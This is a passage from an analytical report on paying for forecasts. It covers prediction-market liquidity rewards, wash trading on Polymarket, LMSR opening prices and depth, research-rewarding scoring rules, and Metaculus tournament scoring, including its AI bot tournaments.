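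The exchanges have closed some of the easier loopholes. Random sampling stops people from posting an order just before each check and cancelling it just after. Once a sports match has begun, Polymarket holds incoming trades for a short delay, during which a maker can post and cancel a quote with no risk of a trade. Polymarket now counts orders in these markets toward rewards only after they have rested for as long as the delay: "An order cannot earn rewards before a taker could fill it."

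Polymarket also pays more when quoting is riskier. Of the $10,000 it pays for a Premier League match, $7,200 is for quotes during play. As in the basketball example, much of what makers lose during a match goes to people who see the public score sooner. Paying makers to bear those losses may be worthwhile only if the exchange wants sports bettors.

It is hard to say how much of the reward money goes to quotes that help nobody. Polymarket didn't publish which market each payment was for, so Singh could only add up the payments by account. The top account received about $1 million, or 11% of the total, and the top five about 22%. The rest went to some 46,000 accounts, averaging roughly $150 each, which he took as a sign that small participants could still earn rewards, though one person may hold several accounts. He also estimated that makers' average spread was 2.3 cents, within the 3 cents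 that orders typically have to meet to earn rewards. This suggests that people quote with the reward in mind, as Polymarket intends, but it doesn't show whether anyone needed the quotes.

If three-quarters of regular makers profited before rewards, as Singh also found, those makers had no overall losses for the rewards to cover. The rewards may have paid for their time and capital, or they may have been larger than necessary. The bids in Kalshi's auction could show which, if Kalshi published them.

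### Trading with oneself

An exchange could pay only for quotes that somebody accepts. *Polymarket offers ‘maker rebate’ to increase liquidity in prediction markets* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that Polymarket did this in January 2026 for its 15-minute cryptocurrency markets. Polymarket's scheme for perpetual futures (contracts that track an asset's price and never expire) combines the two approaches. A separate edition of its *Liquidity Rewards* sets out the rules that applied until late November 2026, under which it shared $75,000 a day among makers who quoted both sides and accounted for at least 1% of the past week's trading.

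Paying for trades gets rid of Carol's idle quotes, but it gives people a reason to trade with themselves. A wash trade leaves its organiser's position unchanged and is made only to make a market look busy. US law prohibits it. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for wash trades in every Polymarket order-book trade from November 2022 to October 2025. Polymarket then charged no trading fees and didn't check identities, so one person could run thousands of accounts for almost nothing. Many users also expected the company to launch a cryptocurrency token and give it away in proportion to past trading, which it eventually confirmed it would do. The quote rewards were probably not the main motive for wash trading, since they didn't depend on trading.

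In one market, an account called MAY175 passed 7,291 shares back and forth with MAY176 about 90 times in half an hour, until an outsider's order got in between. The 200 accounts whose names began with MAY traded over 116 million shares, mostly with each other, and lost a combined $57.86. Cheap shares make it especially easy to inflate volume, because Polymarket reported volume in shares. Another account sold and rebought 12,000 shares, worth at most $24, about 280 times in a few hours.

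Sirolly and colleagues' method looks for accounts that trade mainly with one another, as wash traders do, because looking only for fast buying and selling would also catch honest market makers. Each account starts with a score equal to the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed out its position. The program then repeatedly replaces each account's score with the average of its starting score and its trading partners' mean score, weighted by volume, until the scores settle.

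Two accounts that always close their positions and trade only with each other start with a score of 1 and keep it. An honest day trader also starts at 1, but if her partners' scores average 0.4, hers falls to 0.7. The program flags a trade when both accounts score above a cutoff. It sets the cutoff for each market, between 0.8 and 0.99, to minimize trading between the flagged accounts and everyone else.

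By this measure, nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume looked like wash trading. The share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% that October. Sports markets had a share of 45%, and cryptocurrency markets 3%. Nobody can check these figures against a list of known wash trades, and the method makes mistakes. With its chosen settings, it missed the account that traded the same 12,000 shares 280 times. Fortune (2025) noted that the researchers did not suggest Polymarket was responsible.

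Other studies report lower numbers, partly because they measure different things. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applied the same method to a selection of markets and flagged 13.8% of the shares traded. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) looked only for accounts that traded with themselves and pairs of accounts that quickly swapped maker and taker roles. Across 600 markets, these trades made up a median of 0.97% of trading and a maximum of 22.2%. The paper calls its estimate a lower bound because it would miss chains of three or more accounts.

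*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) set aside accounts that did most of their trading with very few partners. These were 17.7% of accounts but made only 3.9% of purchases by value. Some may not be wash traders, since the test would also catch a newcomer who bought once from a single seller. Their small share of purchases by value fits Sirolly and colleagues' evidence that much of the suspicious volume was in shares that cost next to nothing.

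Volume is therefore a bad thing for a sponsor to pay for and a bad measure of whether a subsidy has worked. Some exchanges still pay for it. Kalshi's *Liquidity and Volume Incentive Programs* mentions rewards for volume on selected markets. Polymarket US's *Incentive Programs* describes a weekly pool that the company divides according to how much each participant spent on contracts, with limits meant to prevent coordinated trading.

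In August 2026, CFTC staff sent the exchanges a letter in which they called some of these programmes "substantially deficient", as O'Boyle (2026) reports in *CFTC Says Some Prediction Market Incentive Programs Are ‘Substantially Deficient’*. According to Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues (2026) in *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*, the staff advised exchanges to work out what behaviour each reward might encourage and watch for it. They also advised against paying more than a programme needs, because a market maker with a guaranteed profit may trade in artificial ways.

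### Who gains from tighter quotes

The exchanges argue that they should pay makers because informed people can't trade without them. Suppose a trader's research leads her to estimate that an event has a 53% chance, and the midpoint is 50%. If the best quotes are 45 and 55 cents, she can't make money and her research stays private. If they are 49 and 51 cents, she can buy 1,000 shares at 51 and expect to earn $20. Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program* similarly argues that deeper markets have tighter spreads and more reliable trades.

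The $20 comes from the makers, and the reward helps persuade them to risk it, so the sponsor pays for information indirectly. Professional makers read public news and move their quotes themselves, so the exchange doesn't have to pay for a correction each time the odds change. This is an advantage over McCluskey's program, which paid people for information about the election. But makers also try hard not to lose to better-informed traders, whereas Mowshowitz wanted sponsors to provide an obviously beatable opponent.

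Dalen (2026), in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, argues that researchers should measure who benefits from professional makers as well as how narrow the spreads are. Dalen's main measure is pass-through, the fraction of an improvement in advertised prices that a group of traders receives. If the advertised spread narrows by 2 cents but slow traders' actual costs fall by only 1 cent, their pass-through is 0.5. Dalen proposes calculating it separately for quiet periods and for moments when news arrives.

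The paper tests this on 320 simulated markets. With more professional activity, the advertised spread narrowed by 14%. But when news hit, trading costs for small, slow traders rose from 11.2 to 11.5 cents, while costs for informed traders fell from 10.4 to 8.9 cents. Forecasts hardly improved, with one standard measure of error getting slightly worse and another slightly better. Dalen built these patterns into the simulation to test the measurements, so they aren't evidence about real exchanges.

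Some evidence comes from the stock market. In 2020 Taiwan's exchange switched from frequent auctions to continuous trading, in which speed matters more. A study described in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* found that after the switch, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more efficient. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

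A sponsor who only wants a good forecast might accept that result, since she is paying to give informed traders better terms. But the slower traders' losses help fund those terms, and if those traders leave, she will have to put in more money herself. She would also struggle to tell what her money had bought. Dalen points out that measuring how much informed traders earn usually takes records of individual accounts, not just prices and trades. Polymarket's records identify accounts, but a researcher would first have to work out which ones belong to the same person.

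## Choosing the opening price and the size of the payout

A sponsor who runs her own LMSR has to choose the opening price and the liquidity parameter b before anyone trades. The example from the first section illustrates both choices. Suppose the question is whether a supplier will deliver on time. The public estimate is 0.9, b is $100, and a trader can spend $50 on research that raises her belief to 0.98 five times out of six and lowers it to 0.5 otherwise.

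### Expected loss against worst-case loss

If the market opens at 0.5 and stays open until everybody knows the answer, the sponsor loses $69.31 whether or not the supplier delivers. If it opens at 0.9, she loses $10.54 when the supplier delivers and $230.26 when it doesn't. If 0.9 is the true probability of delivery, her expected loss is $32.51, so opening at 0.9 instead of 0.5 roughly halves her expected loss but more than triples the most she could lose.

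The sponsor's worst-case loss rises because she has in effect made the correcting trade herself. Zang and colleagues give the formula for opening an LMSR at any price, which amounts to starting the program as though it had already sold some shares. To open at 0.9, it starts as though it had sold b ln 9, or 219.72, YES shares. In a market that opened at 0.5, the first trader would have paid $160.94 for those shares and risked losing all of it, a risk the sponsor now carries.

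Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, describe the maximum loss under any scoring rule as the highest price the sponsor might pay for knowledge beyond her initial estimate. If that estimate is confident, she pays little when it's right and a lot when it's wrong. Opening at 0.9 costs less on average than opening at 0.5 only if the event has more than about a 73% chance. If the market opens at 0.9 when the public estimate is 0.5, the first trader expects to make $51.08 by moving the price to 0.5, compared with $36.81 for moving it from 0.5 to 0.9 when the public estimate is 0.9.

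A sponsor with a fixed budget has a harder choice, because she has to cut b to keep her worst-case loss within budget. The table shows what she can offer if she can lose at most $69.31 and the public estimate is 0.9.

| Opening price | Largest b she can afford | Expected correction payment | Expected information payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $100.00 | $36.81 | $12.79 |
| 0.7 | $57.57 | $6.70 | $7.36 |
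| 0.8 | $43.07 | $1.58 | $5.51 |
| 0.9 | $30.10 | $0.00 | $3.85 |

Opening at 0.9 wastes nothing, but it offers the researcher less than a third as much as opening at 0.5. Opening at 0.8 looks like a decent compromise, since 78% of the expected spending goes to research.

The worst case matters less to a sponsor with many markets. Suppose she runs 100 of them at b = $100, all on unrelated events, each with a 90% chance of happening. Opening at 0.5 costs her $6,931. Opening at 0.9 costs $3,251 on average, and it costs more than $6,931 only if at least 27 of the events fail to happen. The chance of that is about one in a million. But a single strike or recession could make many suppliers late at once. She also has to put up the maximum loss in advance, as Chen and colleagues stress, and for these 100 markets that is about $23,000 if she opens at 0.9.

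### Where an opening price can come from

The opening price doesn't have to be very accurate. Opening at 0.8 instead of 0.5 saves $33.14 of the $36.81 correction payment, even though 0.8 is still ten points off, so the sponsor should be willing to pay up to $33.14 for that guess.

The easiest guess for the opening price is a base rate, such as how often this supplier has been late before. It is inaccurate when the present case differs from the past ones, but it would have been enough for Manifold's market on head transplants, where 50% was never a sensible opening price.

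If another platform has a market on the same question, the sponsor can copy its price. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (Shabashev, 2025) describes a market maker who copies the quotes on a bigger exchange, adds a margin, and offsets each trade there. When someone sells him a NO share for 48 cents, he immediately buys a YES share on the bigger exchange for 51 cents, so he has paid 99 cents for a pair that is certain to pay $1.

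A sponsor can use the same method to insure against losses from her opening price. If she opens at 0.9, she can buy 219.72 NO shares on the other exchange at ten cents each, for $21.97. If the supplier delivers, she loses that money plus at most $10.54 in her own market. If it doesn't, she makes $197.75 on the NO shares and loses at most $230.26 in her own market. Her maximum loss is $32.51 either way, before fees, so she no longer has to trade expected loss against worst case. However, a sponsor who can buy NO shares elsewhere can also read the forecast there for free. The hedge makes more sense when the other exchange covers only part of the question, as Intrade's election market did for McCluskey.

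Copied prices need adjusting for questions that take years to resolve, because money tied up in shares usually earns no interest. In Shabashev's example, a bettor in 2025 who is 80% sure of the winner of the 2028 presidential election would pay less than 64 cents for a share. Even a discount of 4% a year for four years would lower 80 cents to 68. In mid-2025, Polymarket began paying 4% a year on some long-running political markets to reduce this problem.

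A sponsor who asks several experts for probabilities has to combine them into one opening price. One way is to open at the price that trading would have reached anyway. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022) prove in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* that when traders have different beliefs and a fixed dislike of risk (exponential utility), repeated trading takes the price to the geometric mean of their beliefs, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to 100%. For three experts who say 80%, 90% and 97%, that gives about 91%, compared with an ordinary average of 89%.

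The same mathematics shows that a bad opening price can distort the final forecast as well as waste money. In an LMSR, the opening price counts in the average as if it were one more trader's belief, with a weight of b. Each real trader's weight is her risk tolerance in dollars. Someone with a risk tolerance of $100 would accept a coin toss to win $100 only if she could lose no more than about $49. If she believes the probability is 0.9 and trades alone in a market that opened at 0.5 with b = $100, she stops at 0.75. Twenty traders like her would take the price to 0.89. Yu and colleagues therefore advise sponsors to choose the market maker's parameters with care and to attract more traders.

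An opening auction makes traders compete on price for the correction payment instead of racing to collect it. Before trading starts, the sponsor collects bids and finds the single price at which demand equals supply. At each possible price, she offers as many shares as the LMSR would have sold in moving to that price, but she charges every buyer the final price. If several bidders know that the public estimate is 0.9, they push the price to about 90 cents, and she sells 219.72 shares for $197.75 instead of $160.94. She saves the entire correction payment of $36.81, and her maximum loss falls to $32.51, as it does with the hedge.

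The auction doesn't work if only one informed bidder turns up. She earns more by skipping it and collecting the $36.81 when normal trading begins, so the sponsor ends up with the same result as without an auction. Auctions therefore suit questions that already interest several people.

For most other questions, an AI forecast is probably the best starting point. *The Market Is the Reward* cites a three-month tournament, published in 2024, in which the combined forecasts of 12 language models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people. Averaging human and machine forecasts did better still. AI forecasting has improved a lot since then, and by 2026 the best systems were about level with professional forecasters on Metaculus. Asking a model one question usually costs between a few cents and a few dollars, much less than a $36.81 correction payment. The sponsor shouldn't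 treat five answers from the same model as five separate opinions, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Cheap AI forecasts also change what counts as public information. If anyone can get a decent estimate for a dollar, it is part of the public estimate, and a sponsor who opens at 0.5 is paying traders for a forecast she could have gotten from a chatbot herself. The same thing seems to happen in the stock market. *The Market Is the Reward* describes research in which GPT-4 could predict share returns from company news, but less well as more investors adopted language models.

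### Opening thin and adding depth later

A sponsor who doesn't trust any of these sources could let traders find the price while the market is small. Correcting the price from 0.5 to 0.9 costs her $3.68 at b = $10, compared with $36.81 at b = $100. She could then raise b to $100 to make research profitable for traders.

This plan is open to the manipulation that Hanson warned about. A trader who knows when the depth will arrive can push the price from 0.9 back to 0.5 just beforehand, at an expected cost of $3.68, and return it to 0.9 afterwards for an expected gain of $36.81. The sponsor pays her expected net profit of $33.13.

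The trader risks someone else correcting the price first. Her scheme pays only if she has a better than 10% chance of making the large correction herself. That threshold is the old b divided by the new one, so it rises if the sponsor adds depth in smaller proportional steps. It is 50% for a step from $10 to $20 and 80% for a step from $80 to $100. Small steps aren't enough on their own, since a trader who can time every step still makes $33.13 in total. They help when they come at unpredictable times, as in Manifold's gradual release.

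The sponsor could also add depth only when the price is close to its average over the past week. A push that lasts an hour moves a weekly average from 0.9 to 0.898. This rule would hold back depth for a while after real news, but that seems a minor drawback.

*Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2017) uses trading fees to fund the extra depth. Each trader pays a small fee and can trade at most one share. Once a set number of traders have arrived, a deeper market opens at the last price of the previous one, with room for four times as many traders. Only a limited number of people can profit by moving a price to the right level, and anyone who comes after them is trading against a price that is already about right. A stage that fills up has therefore collected more in fees than it lost, and the surplus covers the worst loss of the next stage. The sponsor's expected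 loss stays below a fixed limit however large the market grows.

Opening each stage at the last price still allows the pushing scheme, and if the number of traders is fixed, everybody knows when to push. The one-share limit helps because returning a market with b = $100 from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 220 separate trades, and competitors can make the rest once the first few go through.

Nobody has fully worked out the theory of tying depth to trading volume, though the approach sounds simpler. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) proves that one such design never offers traders a riskless profit, but reports that it is hard to prove that the sponsor's loss stays limited or that honest trading is the best strategy. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* notes that depth based on total volume can never fall, even if trading dries up. People can also fake volume,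 as they did on Polymarket.

Allowing each person only one trade would end the scheme. Ghoneim and Williamson prove that honesty is always a trader's best strategy only if three conditions hold, one of which is that each trader takes part only once. But the sponsor would have to check identities, and nobody could trade again on later news. Ghoneim and Williamson also design markets that don't need the three conditions. These markets make extra payments to traders, and the paper proves that the extra cost can't be any lower.

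I think most sponsors should avoid the problem by getting a good opening price first and offering the full depth from the start. If b changes after that, it should fall, as in Dudík and colleagues' design.

### Scoring rules that reward research

A sponsor who expects only one forecaster doesn't need a market. She can pay that person using a scoring rule chosen for how well it rewards effort. Every proper rule makes honest reporting the best strategy, but some pay much more than others for doing research before answering.

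*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) looks for the proper scoring rule that gives a forecaster the strongest incentive to do research when every payment must lie between zero and a fixed maximum. In its model, the forecaster either does the research or doesn't, and both sides know the prior, which is the probability she would give without the research and corresponds to this report's public estimate.

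With two outcomes, the answer takes only a few steps. Any payment rule is a menu. Each item on it pays x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, so to a forecaster with belief q it is worth qx + (1 − q)y, which is a straight line when drawn against q. She picks the best item for her belief. Her expected payoff, u(q), is therefore the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which makes it a curve that sags in the middle. Doing the research is worth

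E[u(q)] − u(p)

to her, where p is the prior and the average covers all the beliefs the research might lead to. Now keep the height of the curve at p and at both ends, and replace everything else with two straight lines that meet at p. These lines are never below the old curve, so the average goes up while u(p) stays the same. The payments also stay within their limits. The best payoff curve is therefore a V with its point at the prior.

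The two arms of the V are two items on the menu, and a forecaster who knows only the prior must find them equally attractive. The reward for research grows with the difference between their slopes, so the sponsor wants the arms as steep as the maximum payment, B, allows. The reward then comes to

B / max(p, 1 − p) × E[max(q − p, 0)].

With a prior of 0.9 that the supplier delivers on time and a maximum payout of $100, one item pays $100 if the supplier is late and the other pays $11.11 if it delivers on time. Both are worth $10 to someone who believes the prior. The forecaster in effect gets a $10 voucher to bet at the opening odds, which buys either 100 NO shares at 10 cents or 11.11 YES shares at 90 cents.

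If her research confirms the public view, she takes the YES shares, worth $10.89 to her. If it finds a problem, she takes the NO shares, worth $50. The average is $17.41, so the research earns her $7.41 on average. A quadratic rule with the same $100 maximum would pay her only $3.20. Li and colleagues show that the gap is far wider for some kinds of research, where the V-shaped rule offers a reward equal to 1% of the maximum payment and the quadratic rule offers 0.01%.

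The sponsor needs to know the prior but not what the research is likely to find. A mistake about the prior is expensive. Suppose the sponsor builds the rule around 0.5, so that the forecaster wins $100 for calling the outcome correctly either way, when the public estimate is really 0.9. Anyone who knows the public estimate picks YES and expects $90. A forecaster who does the research also expects $90, because she would still pick YES after good news, and after bad news the two choices are equally good. The whole payment is therefore a correction payment. An LMSR that opened at the same wrong price would still pay $12.79 for the research.

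The result also depends on whether the sponsor limits each actual payment or the forecaster's expected payment. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, limit the expected payment. The best payoff curve is again a V with its point at the prior, but the bets are much larger. With a limit of $100, a forecaster who picks YES wins $100 if the supplier delivers and pays $900 if it doesn't. The research is now worth $74.07 to her, ten times as much, provided she is willing and able to risk the $900.

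The V-shaped rule assumes a single piece of research. If the first forecaster has raised the estimate from 0.9 to 0.98 and a second can move it to between 0.95 and 1, the second's work never changes which item is best, so it earns nothing. Chen and Yu show that the familiar rules do better when forecasters can keep refining an estimate. The logarithmic rule is best when someone is learning an unknown frequency from repeated samples, such as a coin's bias from many tosses, and the quadratic rule is best under a broader assumption about how fast each new sample loses value. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) makes a similar point about one forecaster who learns over time, since the best rule for her belief at one moment is not the best for her earlier belief. A market has many forecasters who arrive one after another, which is a good reason to use the logarithmic rule.

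### How large b should be

Research that reveals less takes a larger subsidy to pay for. The $50 of supplier research from the first section needs a b of at least $391, which is its cost divided by the 0.128 nats it yields on average. Research with the same cost would need a b of only $72 if it settled a true fifty-fifty question, but about $2,480 if it moved the estimate from 50% to either 60% or 40%.

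Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, find that the cheapest way to pay for research of known cost, when the forecaster must never lose money, is again a voucher. To set its size, the sponsor takes each belief the research might lead to, divides the forecaster's probability for each outcome by the prior probability, and keeps the larger ratio. This ratio is 1.09 after good news and 5 after bad news, or 1.74 on average. The sponsor then subtracts 1 from the average and divides the cost of the research by the result. The voucher therefore has to be worth $50 / 0.74, or $67.50, which the forecaster can use to buy either a payment of $75 if the supplier delivers or a payment of $675 if it doesn't.

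The table compares the three ways of paying for the research. It assumes that the market closes before the answer is public and, in the first row, that somebody else corrects the price.

| Method | Sponsor's expected cost | Sponsor's maximum loss | Most the researcher can lose on her bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSR opened at 0.5, b = $391 | $194 | $271 | $629 |
| LMSR opened at 0.9, b = $391 | $50 | $900 | $629 |
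| Voucher built around 0.9 | $117.50 | $675 | $0 |

The voucher protects the forecaster from losses, but it costs $67.50 more than the research because she could claim it and bet on the public estimate without doing any research.

Some researchers need this protection, and for them a b of $391 is too low. For a researcher with a risk tolerance of $1,000, b has to be about $670 to make the research worthwhile, even when the market opens at 0.9. If her risk tolerance is below about $400, no value of b is large enough, because she would buy only a limited number of shares even if the price never moved.

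Risk aversion can also make vouchers less informative. A forecaster with a risk tolerance of $100 would rather have a likely $75 than a small chance of $675, and would keep choosing the $75 until her belief fell below about 65%. If her research cut the chance of delivery from 90% to 70%, the sponsor would never find out. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows that the best rule for a risk-averse forecaster still has its turning point at the prior, but with payments adjusted for her risk aversion. If the NO payment stayed at $675, the YES payment would have to drop from $75 to about $12 to make her indifferent at a belief of 90%. To make this adjustment, the sponsor has to know how risk-averse she is. The paper also proves that a rule that keeps every forecaster honest, however risk-averse she is, can reveal little more than which outcome she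 thinks is more likely.

A flat fee avoids these calculations, but it also pays for reports that contain nothing new. *The Market Is the Reward* simulates a sponsor paying a monitor to gather evidence on up to 60 contracts. A monitor paid per report filed the same evidence repeatedly, and the average number of contracts settled wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22.

A larger b also makes the price harder for everyone else to move. Suppose an employee of the supplier hears about a problem and can afford to bet $50 on NO. With b = $100, the bet takes the price from 0.9 to 0.55, but with b = $391 only to 0.79. A sponsor who hopes to recover her money through fees faces another constraint. In Chen and colleagues' model, an order in a very thin market moves the price so far that it leaves no room for a fee. In a very deep market, fee income levels off while the money she has to put up keeps growing.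 Fees can cover that money only at depths in between, and only with enough trading.

The maximum b depends on what the forecast is worth to the sponsor. Suppose a late delivery would cost her $20,000 and a backup supplier would cost $3,000. At a 90% chance of on-time delivery, she doesn't buy the backup and expects to lose $2,000. With the research, she buys it only after bad news, and her expected cost falls to $833. The research is worth $1,167 to her, so she can afford any of the three methods and a generous margin on b.

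If the late delivery would cost only $1,000 and the backup $150, the research is worth $58. In that case, neither the voucher nor the market that opens at 0.5 is worth paying for, and the sponsor should run a market only if she can open it close to 0.9.

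## Metaculus tournaments: prizes, relative scores and bots

The organiser of a forecasting tournament has to compare each forecast with some baseline, even though there is no opening price, and the choice of baseline determines who earns money for repeating the public estimate.

Metaculus runs tournaments in which people enter probabilities instead of buying shares. The best known is the Metaculus Cup, which runs three times a year for four months at a time. Metaculus announces about four questions on current events each Friday and opens them the following Monday. Forecasters can change their answers until a question closes, and the site combines them into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The sponsor's cost is fixed in advance. The autumn 2026 Cup has a pool of $5,000, to which Metaculus will add $2,500 if the Community Prediction beats a guest forecaster,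 Kiko Llaneras.

### Two scores with different starting points

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two scores, both built on the logarithmic rule. The baseline score compares a forecast with pure chance. On a yes-or-no question it is

100 × log₂(2r),

where r is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Saying 50% scores 0 and being certain and right scores 100. A trader would earn the same number of dollars by moving an LMSR from 0.5 to her forecast, with b at about $144.

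The peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's. It is

100 × (ln r − the average of ln r over the other forecasters).

This works like an LMSR with b = $100 in which the other entrants set the opening price.

The table uses the question about the supplier, with a public estimate of 90%. In the last column, everyone else says 90%.

| Forecast | True chance, given the forecaster's information | Expected baseline score | Expected peer score |
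|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | +53 | 0 |
| 90% | 98% | +78 | 0 |
| 98% | 98% | +86 | +5 |

A forecaster who copies the public estimate expects 53 baseline points without doing any research. If she does the research from the first section, which sometimes confirms the common view and sometimes overturns it, her average rises to about 72. About 74% of the researcher's baseline score is therefore a correction payment, the same share as in the LMSR that opened at 0.5. Under the peer score, the copier gets zero and the researcher averages 12.8.

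Metaculus knows that the flat baseline is easy to beat. It kept the baseline score because it wanted one that users could reliably raise with time and effort. That makes sense for a hobby, but a sponsor who paid by this score would mostly be paying forecasters to repeat the public estimate. Tournament prizes depend on peer scores instead.

### When a forecast counts

Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open, with a score of zero for any time before her first forecast. Someone who could earn 12 points by forecasting on the first day earns 6 if she waits until halfway through. The LMSR penalizes waiting only if someone else reveals the same information first.

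If a question resolves early, the remaining days also count as zero in the average. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether someone new will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve early only as a yes. If the average stopped at the landing, forecasters could raise their scores by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later.

Averaging scores over time also rewards people for following the news. Suppose a question is open for 30 days, and on the tenth day an announcement moves the public estimate from 50% to 90%. A forecaster who updates at once, while everyone else takes a week, expects to gain 8.6 points. She would expect only 5.1 points from having better information and forecasting 98% for the entire month while everyone else forecasts 90%. McCluskey's market maker lost money on its stale quotes in much the same way, but here the stale quotes belong to the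 other contestants.

A spot score avoids this by counting only the forecast in place at one moment, usually when the site first reveals the Community Prediction. The site hides the crowd's forecast until then because it beats most individuals, and copying it would earn a decent score. Under time-averaging, the hidden period does little by itself. If it lasts three days out of 30, someone who copies the crowd from the fourth day still earns 90% of the crowd forecast's score. Some tournaments have therefore given the hidden period half or all of a question's weight.

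### Turning points into dollars

At the end of a tournament, Metaculus adds up each forecaster's peer scores, squares the total, and divides the prize pool in proportion to the squares. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Since June 2025 the site has also withheld prizes under $50 and given the money to people with higher scores.

Peer scores always sum to zero across a field, so careful entrants gain the points that careless entrants lose. Careless entrants lose no money, though, so the prizes can again include the correction payment.

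Suppose 51 people enter a tournament made up of questions like the one about the supplier. One researches every question and the other 50 copy the public estimate. The researcher averages 12.8 points per question, the copiers average slightly below zero, and the researcher wins the whole pool. Now suppose ten of the copiers carelessly forecast 50% instead. The researcher's average rises to 20.1, but the remaining 40 copiers now average 7.1 each. If actual scores match these averages, the researcher gets $837 of a $5,000 pool and each remaining copier gets $104, so 83% of the prize money goes to people who contributed no new information.

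In a 50-question tournament, a forecaster earns about $15 more per question by doing the research than by copying. The research cost $50 in the first section, so a tournament with a prize like this has to rely on people who enjoy forecasting or want the reputation.

One person can also enter several times. If ten forecasters tie for a $5,000 pool, each gets $500. If one of them enters nine more copies of her bot, and all 19 entries score about the same, she gets $2,632. Even an entrant who knows nothing can benefit from running two bots that lean in opposite directions, because the loser's negative total costs her nothing. In Metaculus' spring 2026 bot tournament, entries named Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut finished second and fifth. Two different systems from one company may both deserve a prize, but the organiser has to know who owns which account and how much the systems differ.

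### Why a contestant might exaggerate

The logarithmic rule is proper, but the square of a sum of logarithmic scores isn't. Squaring rewards a wide spread of possible totals, and more extreme forecasts widen the spread.

Suppose the field forecasts 50% on every question, and one forecaster correctly believes the probability is 60%. She expects to gain 2.0 peer points per question if she reports 60%, and to lose 0.2 if she reports 70%. Her expected prize is roughly proportional to the expected square of her total score, with negative totals counted as zero, if her share of the pool is small and the other winners' scores stay the same. In a tournament of 50 independent questions, reporting 70% instead of 60% raises that expected square by about 48%. With 300 questions, the same exaggeration lowers it by about 55%, because good and bad luck cancel out more and her average score matters more.

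Metaculus says its rule is "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, and the example supports this. Metaculus also gives less weight to closely related questions, since ten versions of the same question would act like one large bet. But the Cup has only about 50 questions. The temptation to exaggerate is weaker for a forecaster with a bigger advantage. If she believes 75% and says 85%, the expected square of her total score falls by 9% even with 50 questions.

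The rule Metaculus used until March 2024 was worse. It took the exponential of a forecaster's total score, which cancels the logarithm in the scoring rule. On a single question where the crowd's median was 50%, a forecaster who believed 60% could expect to multiply her claim on the prize pool by about 1.04 if she reported 60% and by 1.2 if she reported 100%.

The problem is most severe when only the top rank pays. Suppose ten people believe that an event has a 60% chance, and the best score on this one question wins everything. If they all say 60%, each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. Someone who says 61% wins outright whenever the event happens. The others then have a reason to say 62%, and so on up to 100%. Once everyone says 100%, anyone who switches to 0% has a 40% chance of winning alone. The contest can settle with six people at 100% and four at 0%, where each person again has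 a one-in-ten chance of the prize but none of them has reported what they believe.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own scores. It finds that they should typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe, even under a proper scoring rule.

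Metaculus spreads its money more widely than that, but rank brings other rewards. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), a Russian-language article that warrants some caution because an AI agent wrote it, reports that the London company Mantic raised $25 million in September, after its system beat 676 people in the summer Cup. Such a company has much more reason to care about coming first than about its share of $5,000.

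Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. For each question, the organiser holds a lottery for a single point. A forecaster's chance of winning it is

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average of the other scores),

where n is the number of forecasters and the score comes from a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1. Whoever has the most points at the end wins the prize. This is the peer score again, used as a lottery ticket. She either wins the point or she doesn't, so a wider spread of scores can't help her, and her chance is highest when she reports what she believes. The proof needs news about one question to tell her nothing about the others.

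Keeping forecasters honest this way makes the result depend heavily on luck. Suppose nine of ten forecasters say 50%, the tenth correctly says 60%, and the organiser uses a quadratic score. The tenth has a 10.1% chance of winning each point, and the others have just under 10%. She would need about 650,000 questions before her expected lead over any one rival reached two standard deviations. If the organiser added up the quadratic scores instead, about 380 would be enough. Witkowski and colleagues prove that the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of questions grows, but the winner of a 50-question Cup would be close to random. A real sponsor would probably do better to ask more questions and pay more than one winner.

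### Bots against professionals

Metaculus also runs tournaments for AI forecasting bots, in a series now called FutureEval, and compares the best bots with ten of its professional forecasters. The spring 2026 design fixed several of the problems. That tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Outside bot makers competed for $50,000. The professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts.

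Metaculus chose the ten best bots using only questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the questions used to compare the teams. It then combined each team's forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions, and gave the teams a head-to-head score, which is like a peer score with two contestants. A negative score means the professionals did better.

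| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
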